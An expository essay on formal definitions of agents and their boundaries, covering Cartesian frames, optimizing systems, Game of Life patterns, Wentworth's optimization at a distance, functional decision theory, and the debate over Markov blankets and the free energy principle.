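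The person sees the rain only in the sense of having every possible way of responding to it; the matrix has no separate part for eyes or a window. The theory also doesn't determine which rows are basic actions and which are policies built from them. It is natural to treat "always" and "never" as basic, but *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that one could equally start with "suit the weather" and "defy the weather", in which case always carrying an umbrella would be the complicated policy.

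In a third version, a meteor may hit the Earth before the person is born. This adds a column to the four-row matrix, and every cell in that column contains the same world, "meteor". Since every row now includes the meteor world, if one row lies entirely inside a property, no row can lie entirely outside it. The person therefore controls nothing, but can still ensure some things, such as "if there is no meteor, there is an umbrella".

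By the definition, this person also observes whether the meteor strikes, even though they never exist in the world where it does. Every option has the same result in that column, so any option counts as following any instruction about what to do there. One remedy for the loss of control is to treat ensurable properties as the agent's outputs. Another is to assume no meteor strikes, which deletes the column and restores the four controllable properties. Whether the person controls anything therefore depends on which environments the modeller includes.

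### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

In the extreme cases, control and observation are opposites. If the agent is a bystander with only one option and the environment picks among the four umbrella-and-weather worlds, the agent controls none of the 16 properties of those worlds but observes all of them. If the agent picks among the four worlds and the environment has only one option, the agent controls all 14 non-trivial properties and observes none of them.

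In this theory, an agent observes a fact if it can condition its choices on that fact. An agent with only one option therefore counts as observing every fact, odd as that sounds, because "if it rains, do this, and otherwise do this" is an option it already has.

Garrabrant proves that if the environment has at least one option, no property is both controllable and observable. Suppose *S* were both, and pick any environment option *e*. The agent can prevent *S*, so it has an option *a*₀ with *a*₀ · *e* outside *S*. It can also ensure *S*, so it has an option *a*₁ with *a*₁ · *e* inside *S*. Because it observes *S*, it has an option *a* that copies *a*₀ in worlds inside *S* and *a*₁ in worlds outside *S*. Then *a* · *e* is inside *S* exactly when it is outside *S*, which is a contradiction.

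If *a* · *e* is inside *S*, then it equals *a*₀ · *e*, which is outside *S*. If *a* · *e* is outside *S*, then it equals *a*₁ · *e*, which is inside *S*. Both cases are contradictory, so no property is both controllable and observable in a frame with at least one environment option *e*. The impossible option *a* is like a resolution to carry an umbrella if and only if one is not carrying an umbrella. In a frame with at least one agent option but no environment options, every property is both controllable and observable, because there are no cells to check.

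The same argument gives a quick test for observability. If an agent observes *S*, then each column of its matrix lies either entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether *S* holds. Passing this test doesn't prove that the agent observes *S*. In the two-row umbrella matrix, rain passes, but the person doesn't observe it.

This result suggests an order in time, since the environment must settle what an agent observes before the agent can act on it. Shah's newsletter illustrates this with a game of chess. In the frame for Alice's whole game, she doesn't observe Bob's first move, because her own first move cannot depend on it. If a modeller assigns her first move to the environment instead, the remaining agent does observe Bob's first move. Repeating this for each of Alice's moves gives a series of agents, each controlling less of the game and observing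 more of it than the one before.

### Swapping the agent and the environment

Every frame has a dual, which exchanges *A* and *E*. In terms of the matrix, rows become columns and columns become rows. The dual of the two-row umbrella frame is this:

| | Umbrella | No umbrella |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, rain |
| Sun | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |

The weather is now the agent, and the person is its environment. Under the same definitions, the weather controls whether it rains and observes nothing of interest. The four worlds have not changed, and nothing in the matrix makes the person a better choice of agent than the weather.

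The four-row frame is less symmetrical. In its dual, the weather still controls whether it rains but doesn't observe the umbrella. If the person carries an umbrella only in rain, the weather's choice determines whether there is an umbrella, so that column fails the test. Being able to observe the other side doesn't identify the agent, because the bystander observes everything, and a stone with a single option would too.

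Requiring an agent to observe something and control something would exclude the stone, but a modeller can make a device meet that requirement by adding rows. Suppose a room is either cold or warm, and the worlds record this along with whether the heater is on. A modeller could give a thermostat four rows: always heat, never heat, heat only when the room is cold, and heat only when it is warm. The thermostat then has the same kind of matrix as the person who knows the weather, so it observes whether the room is cold and controls whether the heater is on. A real thermostat heats only when the room is cold. If the modeller includes only that row, the thermostat observes everything and controls nothing.

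Shah deliberately applies the theory to the Earth's atmosphere, which nobody would call an agent. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets in its environment either melt or do not.

| | Ice sheets melt | Ice sheets do not melt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trap sunlight | hot | neutral |
| Do not trap sunlight | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer by trapping sunlight, and it can prevent a hot world by not trapping sunlight. It controls nothing, because "neutral" appears in both rows. Shah says that the atmosphere shouldn't be modelled as an agent, and that he chose the example so that readers would focus on the rule.

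The atmosphere's lack of control doesn't explain what is wrong with treating it as an agent, because the person threatened by a meteor controls nothing either. The atmosphere also gains control if the worlds are described in more detail. Shah describes a version with four worlds, which specify separately whether the atmosphere trapped sunlight and whether the ice melted. That matrix has the same form as the two-row umbrella matrix, so the atmosphere controls whether it traps sunlight just as the person controls the umbrella.

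### Coarse and fine worlds

The atmosphere example depends on how much detail the worlds record. If a modeller ignores some of it, several fine-grained worlds merge into one coarse-grained world, and some options may become indistinguishable. Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only in duplicate rows or columns as equivalent.

In one example, someone decides whether to ask for chocolate without knowing what is available. The options could be only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the worlds record which snack the person gets, these four possibilities are four different columns. If the worlds record only how much the person enjoys the snack, and apples and oranges are equally enjoyable, the four columns reduce to two.

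What an agent observes can also change. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a later part of Garrabrant's series, describes an AI system that has to say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer, which heats up the machine, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can also say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking, either staying cool or wasting energy first.

If the worlds leave out heat, the system observes whether the number is prime, because it can answer right or wrong in any combination. If the worlds include heat, it doesn't, because observing would require an option that matches a cool "prime" for prime numbers and a cool "not prime" for the rest. The system cannot get every answer right without heating up.

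More generally, if the worlds are so detailed that every cell of a matrix contains a different one, as happens if each world records which option the agent took, an agent with at least two options observes only trivial properties. A conditional policy has to match one option in some columns and a different option in others. When no two cells are the same, an option that matches another in any column must be that same option, so it can't match two different ones. Observation, in this sense, therefore requires a description that leaves something out. The narrowing in Flint's definition has the same requirement, since it disappears from a complete physical description of a closed system.

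### Subagents

Agents that overlap, such as a football player and the player's team, are hard to represent in game theory. Garrabrant and colleagues define subagents to cover such cases. In their example, a personal assistant at a corporation might be a subagent of the sales department and of the whole corporation, but not of the finance department.

Shah's simplest case is a red button that Alice and Bob can each press. The worlds record only whether anyone pressed it. Treated as one agent, the two of them control the button completely. From Alice's point of view, Bob is part of the environment:

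| | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice does not press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice and Bob can each ensure that the button is pressed, but neither can prevent it alone, so neither controls the button. As a team they can do both, so the team controls the button, which is the only thing to control in this example. Alice's and Bob's frames alone don't determine the team's frame, because they leave open whether there is a third person who might press the button.

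To state this in general, let *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) be the world that results from Alice's choice *x*, Bob's choice *y* and the state *z* of everything else. The two frames use the same function but group its inputs differently:

Team: the agent chooses (*x*, *y*) and the environment chooses *z*

Alice: the agent chooses *x* and the environment chooses (*y*, *z*)

Moving *y* from the agent to the environment is called externalizing, and moving it the other way is called internalizing. Both formalize moving an agent boundary. For example, let *x* be the thermostat's signal, *y* whether the heater obeys the signal, and *z* whether a window is open. The thermostat and heater together can ensure that the heater is on, but the thermostat alone can't, because the heater may not obey. Each of Sutton and Barto's four places to draw the line around a driver would likewise group the inputs differently.

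An agent can also become a subagent by giving up options. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road. If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, the matrix loses one row, and the committed driver is a subagent of the original one. If the person who knows the weather promises to ignore it, the matrix loses its two conditional rows and becomes the matrix of the person who doesn't know the weather. Ignorance and a promise to act as if ignorant are therefore equivalent in the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that every subagent relation combines the two kinds of step. The larger agent first gives up some options, and what remains acts as a team that includes the subagent.

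Externalizing does not always undo internalizing. If a modeller starts with the person who does not know the weather and internalizes the rain, the resulting agent picks both the umbrella and the weather. Externalizing the rain then returns the weather to the environment, but the agent keeps a separate choice of umbrella for rain and for sun. This gives the four-row matrix, in which the person knows the weather. Applying the same two steps to the four-row matrix leaves it unchanged. Garrabrant proved in general that an agent with at least one option observes a property exactly when internalizing and then externalizing it leaves the frame unchanged.

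The first of these steps also shows how permissive the theory is. A modeller can treat the weather as something a person chooses, even if that person has no influence over it, and the result is still a valid frame.

### Could, does and should

The theory of Cartesian frames formalizes what an agent could do under a given division of the world. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* says explicitly that the theory isn't about what the agent does or should do. Garrabrant and colleagues want to add probabilities over environments so that the theory can express claims such as "this agent maximizes expected utility". They also want to add a theory of utility, which they expect to be easier to add.

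A target set is a subset of worlds, so one can ask whether an agent controls it. Suppose the thermostat can aim at 20 degrees or at 15, and the environment's options are the 42 starting states of the heated room. Let the worlds record only whether the room is near 20 or near 15 degrees after 20 steps. The row for aiming at 20 then contains "near 20" in all 42 columns, and the row for aiming at 15 contains "near 15" in all 42.

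The thermostat controls where the room ends up. In the dual frame, the starting state is the agent, and none of its 42 options affects the outcome. The broad basin that Flint requires appears in the matrix as identical columns, and the ability to change the target appears as rows that differ.

The matrix does not record which row the thermostat follows. A thermostat that can bring the room to 20 degrees from any starting state, but never does, has the same frame as one that always does. Flint's definition covers where the room's temperature will end up, but not what else the thermostat could have done. Describing an agent that reliably pursues a goal seems to require both kinds of information.

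The theory also gives no rule for choosing the division. It can compare frames over the same worlds and show that one agent is a subagent of another or has more options, but it treats the person, the weather and the atmosphere as equally valid choices of agent. Later work has not settled this question. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the division as specific to each agent, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) leaves open how to choose a frame of reference.

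Garrabrant moved on to a framework called finite factored sets. The podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021) introduces it as an attempt to model how things depend on one another without taking "belief" or "agency" as basic notions.

Shah welcomed Cartesian frames as the first nice formal treatment of where to draw the line around an agent, a question AI safety researchers had been discussing. He also warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Filan had wanted a similar method for detecting optimization. A Cartesian frame cannot provide either method, because someone has to choose the agent's options before the matrix can be built.

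## What must be added to an optimizing system to get an agent, 2021 to 2022

Flint treats agents as a special case of optimizing systems. In *The ground of optimization*, a robot that carries a ball to a chosen spot belongs to a goal-directed agent system, a tree is an optimizing system without being an agent, and a program that recognises faces in photographs is neither. One candidate for what the robot has and the tree lacks is an agent boundary. The case for it rests on four claims:

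- An agent follows a policy, and a policy has inputs and outputs.
- To ask what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise, one must vary its action and hold the rest fixed.
- A goal must belong to something.
- An agent must persist as one thing.

### Testing the four claims

Dovetail's wiki page *Agent* argues that an agent needs inputs and outputs by imagining the same system in many different environments. A sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment may make them worse in another, so a system that does well in all of them must find out which one it is in and have some way to affect it. Dovetail lists five parts of an agent: a boundary (which may be fuzzy), input/output channels, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism for choosing actions.

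The heated room as a whole needs no inputs, because the temperature and the heater are both part of its state. Dovetail's argument is also weaker than it looks as a proof that agents need boundaries, because putting "the same system" in another environment assumes that the system can be separated from its present one. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* leaves open how far agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Other work assumes a boundary between agent and environment from the start, as *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* does in its analysis of how agents reason.

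Defining an optimizing system also requires "what if" questions, because a basin of attraction describes what would happen from other starting states. Those questions change the state but not the dynamics, so we can answer them from the heated room's list of transitions. The list doesn't include the thermostat leaving the heater off at 15 degrees. An experimenter could imitate that by forcing the room to 14 degrees with the heater off, but to know which state to force, they must already have separated the thermostat's contribution from the air's. This is the hardest of the four claims to avoid.

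An optimizing system can have a target set that isn't any agent's goal. Suppose a room has a heater that runs below 22 degrees and a cooler that runs above 18, each strong enough to change the temperature by one degree per step. Between 19 and 21 degrees, both run and cancel out. The room ends up somewhere in that range from any starting temperature, so the target set of the whole system is 19 to 21 degrees. The room never settles at 22, the heater's setting, or at 18, the cooler's. To say that the two devices have conflicting goals, one has to draw a boundary around each.

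Flint's definition of an optimizing system does not identify which part of the system has the goal, which is a problem for AI safety. "Intent alignment" means that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants. In Flint's terms, we can say that the AI and the operator together tend towards what the operator wants, but there is no obvious way to say that the AI is *trying*.

Optimizing systems must also persist, though the requirement is looser. Flint says that an optimizing system "dies" when something pushes it beyond the edge of its basin, and describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth crossing that edge. No single part has to survive. A new team could replace the builders in the sealed chamber overnight and finish the house. An agent that acts on earlier observations needs something to carry the memory forward, but it need not be the same physical object throughout, since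 the thermostat's one bit could move to another device.

Cartesian frames suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Take an agent option *a*, a large set *B* of environment options, and a small set *S* of worlds. The agent optimizes for *S* if it actually follows *a*, and

*a* · *b* ∈ *S* for every *b* in *B*

The set *B* plays the same role as Flint's basin and disturbances. But Flint's disturbances can occur anywhere, while *B* contains only environment options, so it can't represent a cut wire inside the agent.

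### Patterns in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar had the same difficulty when they tried to make Flint's ideas precise in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules are deterministic and include no concept of an agent, but patterns on the grid can travel, repair themselves and compute.

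Krakovna and Kumar matched four of Flint's examples to patterns in the game.

| Flint's example | Pattern | Optimizing system? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottle cap | Block, a motionless two-by-two square | No | It only stays in place, and is easy to disrupt |
| Satellite in orbit | Glider, which travels diagonally | No | It does not return to its path after a collision |
| Ball in a valley | Eater, which absorbs some gliders and regains its shape | Yes | Many different boards end with only the eater left |
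| Ball in a valley with a robot | Mobile eater, a hypothetical pattern that hunts for others | Yes | It would cope with more than an ordinary eater |

Their definitions start from a pattern *p*, which stands for the agent, and a context *c*, which stands for its surroundings. Both are states of the whole grid, so agent and environment consist of the same material. A mask *m* marks the cells where the agent goes. An operation called instantiation then combines the two:

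*c*ₘ(*p*)(*i*, *j*) = *p*(*i*, *j*) if *m*(*i*, *j*) is true, and *c*(*i*, *j*) otherwise

By default, the mask covers the agent's live cells and a border one cell wide. The combined board then runs by the ordinary rules. The pattern *p* is robust for a set of boards *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every context in *C*, the combined board eventually reaches *P*. For example, an eater is robust for "nothing is left but the eater" within contexts that contain only gliders approaching it along a suitable path. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts within which *p* is robust for *P*.

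A pattern is retargetable with respect to a set of goals if, within some fixed set of contexts, a small change to the pattern can make it robust for any one of those goals. For example, a glider gun, which keeps emitting gliders, can be rotated to send one into any quarter of the board, provided nothing is in the way. A rotation changes many cells but is simple to describe, so whether it counts as small depends on the measure, and Krakovna and Kumar did not settle on one. They also suspected that robustness and retargetability conflict. A pattern that works as a computer is easy to retarget by changing its input, so it is not robust to surroundings that change its input.

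These definitions bring back the agent boundary that Flint had left out. Krakovna and Kumar introduced instantiation because the question "what would this agent do in a different context?" otherwise has no meaning in a deterministic world without a boundary. When a reader asked whether the mask that marks this boundary follows a moving glider, they replied that it applies only at the start and is irrelevant afterwards.

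Even a temporary boundary affects which disturbances count. If someone deletes one cell of a block, the block is whole again a step later, because the empty corner has three live neighbours. The intact block and the four versions missing one cell therefore all lead to the same board, which looks like a very small case of what Flint describes. But in the Game of Life definitions, *p* always starts intact and only the context varies, so the definitions don't cover this repair. A context can include a glider that will hit the pattern later, but Krakovna and Kumar thought that some outside interference probably can't be represented this way.

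Flint's definition doesn't need the mask here, because its basin and target set can consist of whole boards. The mask lets us ask questions about the eater in particular, such as how it would fare elsewhere or what a small change to it would do. We need a boundary to ask such questions about a part, but not to describe the whole as optimizing.

Krakovna and Kumar first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few live cells scattered on it soon die out. They withdrew this after realising that any finite pattern would qualify for the same reason. One reader thought it was acceptable for every finite pattern to qualify. If two planets 20 light-years away are about to collide whatever people on Earth do, the universe as a whole reliably reaches a state in which they have collided. But this reveals nothing interesting about people, because the two regions don't affect each other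 in time. The reader proposed using that causal independence to split the universe into separate optimizers, which would base the boundary on the dynamics instead of imposing it with a mask.

Changing a single cell typically makes most patterns in the game disintegrate. One proposed way to protect a pattern from any single glider is to surround it with a wall that collapses predictably when hit, triggering machinery inside to rebuild the wall. Such a wall would be a boundary on the board itself, whether or not an analyst draws one.

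### Optimization at a distance

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed that agents are things that optimize what is far away from them. He began by dividing a network of causes and effects into an agent and an environment. Arrows into the agent are observations, and arrows out of it are actions.

Wentworth saw three problems with this picture. Air molecules constantly bump into a person's hair, and nobody would call those collisions actions or observations. People also move the line, as when a driver thinks of the car as part of themselves. And drawing the line around a rock lets one say that the rock optimizes its own "actions", since it does exactly what it does.

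Distance is meant to solve all three. Two parts of the network are far apart if many layers of causes lie between them. Someone planning a party is far from it because their actions affect it only through a long series of intermediate states of the world. *The Telephone Theorem*, on which Wentworth relied, states that only information the layers conserve perfectly gets through a long enough series of them. In a box of gas, for instance, collisions scramble the positions of individual molecules but conserve the total energy.

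Wentworth therefore redefined actions and observations as the small summary of information that gets from the agent to distant parts of the world, or from them to the agent. This summary leaves out most collisions with hair and keeps a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Moving the boundary by a few layers doesn't change the summary much, so it no longer matters exactly where the skin ends. The rock is excluded if it has no systematic effect on anything distant.

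One objection is that any distant goal has an equivalent nearby one. If *u*(*X*) is the value of a distant outcome *X*, one can give each action *A* the value

*u*′(*A*) = E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A*)]

Here "do" means that someone sets the action from outside. Whoever optimizes *u* therefore also optimizes *u*′, which concerns only their own actions. Wentworth replied that the reverse doesn't hold, because every system optimizes something nearby, even if only its own behaviour, but not necessarily anything far away. He acknowledged that he had not shown that optimizing something far away distinguishes some systems from others.

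A related result concerns how much optimization reaches a distant target. Let *M*₀ be the optimizer's actions and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on the successive layers. Compare the probabilities with the optimizer at work ("opt") to those under some reference behaviour ("ref"). The bits of optimization at layer *i* are the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

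*D*(*M*ᵢ) = Σ P(*m* | opt) log₂ [P(*m* | opt) ÷ P(*m* | ref)]

The sum runs over all possible states *m* of the layer. Wentworth proved that

*D*(*M*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ *D*(*M*ᵢ)

so the number of bits can stay the same or fall with distance, but never rise.

Suppose a thermostat always signals "on", and the reference is a coin toss between "on" and "off". The signal carries one bit of optimization. If the heater follows the signal 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, it is on with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, which is 0.53 bits of optimization. If the room then ends up warm with probability 0.9 when the heater is on and 0.1 when it is off, it is warm with probability 0.82, and 0.32 bits remain.

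The proof computes the joint divergence of two neighbouring layers, *M*ᵢ and *M*ᵢ₊₁, in two ways. It equals *D*(*M*ᵢ) plus any divergence added by the step from *M*ᵢ to *M*ᵢ₊₁. The step adds none, because only the optimizer's behaviour changes between the two cases and the world beyond it works the same way. The joint divergence also equals *D*(*M*ᵢ₊₁) plus a term that can't be negative, so *D*(*M*ᵢ₊₁) can't exceed *D*(*M*ᵢ). The mathematics was already known, and textbooks use it to derive a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

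The choice of reference determines how informative the limit is. A video game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second takes in 36 million bits in an hour. If the reference is random input, a player can't guarantee any outcome that random input would produce with a probability below 1 in 2^36,000,000. If the reference is no input, which is what a game without a player usually receives, any other input has infinite divergence and the theorem sets no limit.

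A few bits can also have very large effects. For example, a few lines of code sent to a server might start an AI that reshapes the world. Wentworth accepted this, but pointed out that the sender would need more bits to choose what the AI aims for.

The theorem requires all of the optimizer's influence to enter at the first layer. A thermostat that rechecks the room ten minutes later and corrects the temperature adds optimization at a later layer, so the simple chain of layers doesn't describe it. Wentworth agreed that a model of agency needs influence to run in both directions.

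Distance also has to be measured from something, and Wentworth's argument assumes that somebody has already chosen a boundary. *The Telephone Theorem* describes the layers as a series of nested Markov blankets, each of which screens off everything inside it from everything outside. The proposal removes only the need to place the boundary precisely. Moving it from a driver's skin to the car may leave the agent much the same, but moving it to a different part of the world can pick out a different agent.

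One reader imagined a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, and asked whether the optimizer was the rock, the person or both. Wentworth said that his proposal wasn't meant to settle such cases. It gives a necessary condition for being an agent and leaves out others, including robustness to changes in the environment. A bacterium that swims towards food is also a difficult case, because the chemicals it follows are right next to it. Wentworth answered that the bacterium optimizes its own future state, which is distant in time. That answer works only if one can say which future thing is the same bacterium, so it relies on the claim about persistence.

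### The agent as an algorithm

In functional decision theory, an agent need not occupy one place. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that a rational agent should choose the output of its decision procedure, wherever that procedure runs, instead of a physical act. They illustrate this with two people who reason identically and must each cooperate or defect, in separate rooms and without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

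Someone who considers only the causal effects of their own act will defect, because defecting earns them an extra $1,000 whatever the other person does. Each then gets $1,000. A functional decision theorist cooperates, reasoning that "this very line of thought" will end the same way in both rooms. The two people are like two calculators working out 6,288 + 1,048. Neither influences the other, but both must display 7,336 if they work properly. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares (2020), concludes that you control what your twin's algorithm does, because it is the same algorithm as yours.

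On this view, an agent should choose as though its decision determines some of the things correlated with it, but not others. If someone predicts your choice using an accurate model of how you decide, you should choose as though your decision also determines the prediction. If a lesion in your arteries makes you both like smoking and likely to get cancer, you should treat the lesion as a fact about the world, because it isn't computing your decision.

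In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Andrew Critch argues that an agent using functional decision theory still draws a boundary, but around every part of the world that runs the same function. Algorithms need some definition of their inputs, outputs, insides and outsides to recognise one another as the same. In Critch's view, functional decision theory has therefore moved the problem of drawing a boundary from physical space to the space of possible algorithms.

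An argument by William MacAskill supports this reply. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" abroad too, but the same algorithm if it means "positive" there. MacAskill concludes that no fact settles which algorithm a physical process runs until somebody interprets its inputs and outputs. If he is right, the algorithm can't replace the boundary, because identifying the algorithm requires interpreting what goes in and what comes out.

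MacAskill also describes a series of cases that run gradually from a lesion to a predictor. The theory's advice must reverse somewhere in the series, although no small physical change seems important enough to explain the reversal. Defenders could answer with a theory of when two processes perform the same computation. MacAskill doubts that this would help, because on most such theories a single process performs many computations at once.

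### Agency in separate pieces

Describing agency as a set of capacities also avoids the need for a single bounded agent. An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan, and the means to carry out its plans. One person usually has all four, but they can also be divided among different people or groups. A company's board does much of the company's planning, and a homeowner may explain a problem to an adviser who works out what to do.

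AI systems built on language models often have this divided form. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts them with brains, which are built to control a body and make predictions as a by-product. Developers train a language model to predict text, then add control through tools and surrounding software. This separation makes the parts easier to change and govern separately, but creates a bottleneck where the model meets the software.

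Dividing agency in this way adds boundaries, because information has to pass between the pieces and each piece needs its own inputs and outputs. But it undermines the idea that a single boundary must enclose both a goal and whatever pursues it. When a doctor follows the wishes of a patient in a coma, the goal comes from the patient and the doctor does the planning and acting, so a boundary around either person leaves out the other's part.

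## Markov blankets as agent boundaries, 2013 to 2022

Cartesian frames and Wentworth's layers both start from a boundary that somebody has already chosen. A Markov blanket seems to offer a way to find one, because whether some variables screen off an inside from an outside depends only on probabilities. In *Life as we know it* (2013), the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that the boundaries of living things are Markov blankets. He also claimed that anything with a blanket will behave as if it infers the state of its surroundings. If both claims were right, one could locate an agent from a system's statistics without stipulating its boundary.

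### Pearl's definition

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988, in work on Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which arrows point to each variable from the variables it directly depends on, and no path of arrows returns to its starting point. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues draw a small network for the knee-jerk reflex, in which a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer and the leg kicks.

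| Variable | Direct causes |
| --- | --- |
| Hammer strikes (*H*) | the doctor's intention |
| Brain sends a command (*C*) | the patient's intention |
| Spinal neurons fire (*N*) | *H* and *C* |
| Somebody else kicks the leg (*K*) | none in the network |
| Leg moves (*M*) | *N* and *K* |

The blanket of the spinal neurons contains the hammer strike, the brain's command, the leg movement and the other person's kick:

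P(*N* | all other variables) = P(*N* | *H*, *C*, *M*, *K*)

The two intentions are outside the blanket. Once you know whether the hammer struck, learning that the doctor meant to strike gives you no more information about the neurons.

The kick belongs in the blanket even though it doesn't affect the neurons. Suppose the neurons fire with probability 0.5, given what you know about the hammer and the brain's command. A kick is equally likely, and the leg moves if either happens. When you see the leg move, the probability that the neurons fired rises to 0.67. If you then learn that somebody kicked the leg, the probability falls back to 0.5, and if you learn that nobody did, it rises to 1.

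### Internal, external, sensory and active states

Friston divides the blanket into sensory states and active states, which gives four kinds of state. The division restricts which states can directly influence which others. The last column applies the division to the heated room, with a thermometer added.

| Kind of state | Can directly depend on | In the heated room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External | external, sensory, active | air temperature |
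| Sensory | external, sensory, active | thermometer reading |
| Active | sensory, active, internal | heater |
| Internal | sensory, active, internal | the thermostat's stored bit |

In a cell, the membrane's surface is sensory, the protein filaments beneath it are active, and the rest of the interior is internal. Friston considers such blankets almost inevitable. If forces act only over short distances, parts that are far apart can affect each other only through whatever lies between them. (Critch later adapted the idea for alignment research by treating influence inward and influence outward separately.)

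The argument about inference assumes that the system visits each of its states with a stable long-run frequency. Apart from random jolts and circulating motion, such a system drifts towards the states it visits most. The internal and active states take part in this drift, so they move as if they had information about external states, even though the blanket keeps those states from affecting them directly.

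Friston makes this precise by treating each internal state as encoding a belief, which is a probability distribution *q* over the external states. Let *s*, *a* and *i* be the present sensory, active and internal states, and let *p* be the actual probabilities of the external states given all three. The free energy is

*F* = −log₂ P(*s*, *a*, *i*) + *D*(*q* ‖ *p*)

The first term, called surprise, is large when the present states are rare. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the actual probabilities.

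Suppose a thermometer reads "cold" half the time and "warm" half the time, and either reading is right with probability 0.9. The surprise of the reading alone is 1 bit. If the thermostat encodes a probability of 0.9 that the reading is right, the divergence is zero, so the free energy is also 1 bit. If it encodes a probability of 0.5, the free energy is 1.74 bits. Perception can lower free energy by improving the belief, and action can lower it by replacing a rare reading with a more common one.

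According to the free energy principle, the internal and active states of any system with a Markov blanket change, on average, in ways that reduce *F*. Friston says only that such a system will *appear* to infer, so a cell can satisfy the principle without reasoning.

### A simulated primordial soup

Friston simulated 128 small subsystems to show blankets emerging without a designer. Each had a position, a velocity and three electrochemical quantities that fluctuated chaotically and responded to the average among neighbours within one unit of distance. The subsystems strongly repelled each other at close range, but those in similar electrochemical states also weakly attracted each other. Another force pulled everything towards the centre. Friston chose a third of them at random and prevented these from influencing others electrochemically.

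After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston listed which subsystems had come close enough to interact during the last 256 seconds. He used the list to score how strongly each subsystem belonged to the most interconnected cluster, and labelled the eight with the highest scores internal. He then used Pearl's rule to find their Markov blanket, and the subsystems outside both groups were external. Blanket members that external subsystems could influence were sensory, and the others were active. Of the 128 subsystems, 82 were external, which leaves 38 in the blanket.

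The eight internal subsystems lay close together with the blanket around them. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the forces were short-range and the soup was dense. They also object that Friston chose the number eight arbitrarily and built his list from electrochemical influences while ignoring the physical forces. Choosing different internal subsystems would have produced a different blanket.

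Friston then tested whether the inside carried information about the outside. He used the internal subsystems' electrochemical fluctuations to predict how each external subsystem moved. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five external subsystems were more predictable than any in the control, which had a 0.00052 probability of happening by chance. The most predictable of the five was the farthest away.

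The correlation across the blanket is weak evidence of inference. Friston himself compares it to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronized through slight movements of the beam they hung from and needed no beliefs about each other to do so. He also leaves open whether the internal subsystems anticipated the distant movements or helped cause them.

In a last test, he stopped one group of subsystems (internal, sensory or active) from influencing its neighbours electrochemically and ran the soup for another 512 seconds. An undisturbed soup kept its arrangement, but disabling any one of the three groups made the arrangement break up, with internal subsystems drifting out through the former blanket. This is better evidence that the cluster maintained itself, though it doesn't depend on describing the cluster as having beliefs.

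### Separation without screening off

The table of four kinds of state shows which influences are possible, whereas screening off concerns probabilities. In a Bayesian network, the arrows guarantee that a variable's blanket screens it off. But an agent's actions affect what it senses next, so an agent and its environment form a loop, and Bayesian networks have no loops. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) prove in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that neither the table's limits on influence nor screening off implies the other.

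The inside and the outside can have no direct influence on each other and still not be independent given the blanket's present state. Suppose the blanket is a coin that is flipped every second, and the inside and the outside each copy the result from one second ago. Neither influences the other directly, but they always match, and knowing the current flip doesn't help predict either of them.

Biehl and colleagues give an example with one quantity of each kind. The quantities influence each other linearly, with some random noise, and only in the ways the table allows. Given the sensory and active states, the external and internal states still have a correlation of 0.15. In another of their examples, the internal and external states influence each other directly, but the effects cancel exactly, so the blanket still screens them off from each other.

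Screening off can also fail to different degrees. If the coin keeps its previous face with probability 0.9 and otherwise flips, knowing its present face reduces the information that inside and outside share from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. If it keeps its face with probability 0.99, only 0.08 bits remain. Possati (2025) treats blanketing as a matter of degree.

The proof that internal states appear to infer external ones also has gaps. It requires a suitable belief to exist for every system with a blanket, but Biehl and colleagues construct systems that meet both conditions and have no such belief. Even when one exists, it can be arbitrarily inaccurate. Friston had argued that the divergence between the belief and the actual probabilities must be at its minimum because its slope is zero, but a constant divergence also has zero slope, however large it is. For example, if a thermostat encodes even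 odds whatever the thermometer reads, the divergence is always 0.74 bits.

Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They said the principle covers only blankets that arise because the parts of a system have few direct influences on each other, and acknowledged that early versions had not made this explicit. In their view, the counterexamples refute one way of writing the equations but not the lemma's assumptions.

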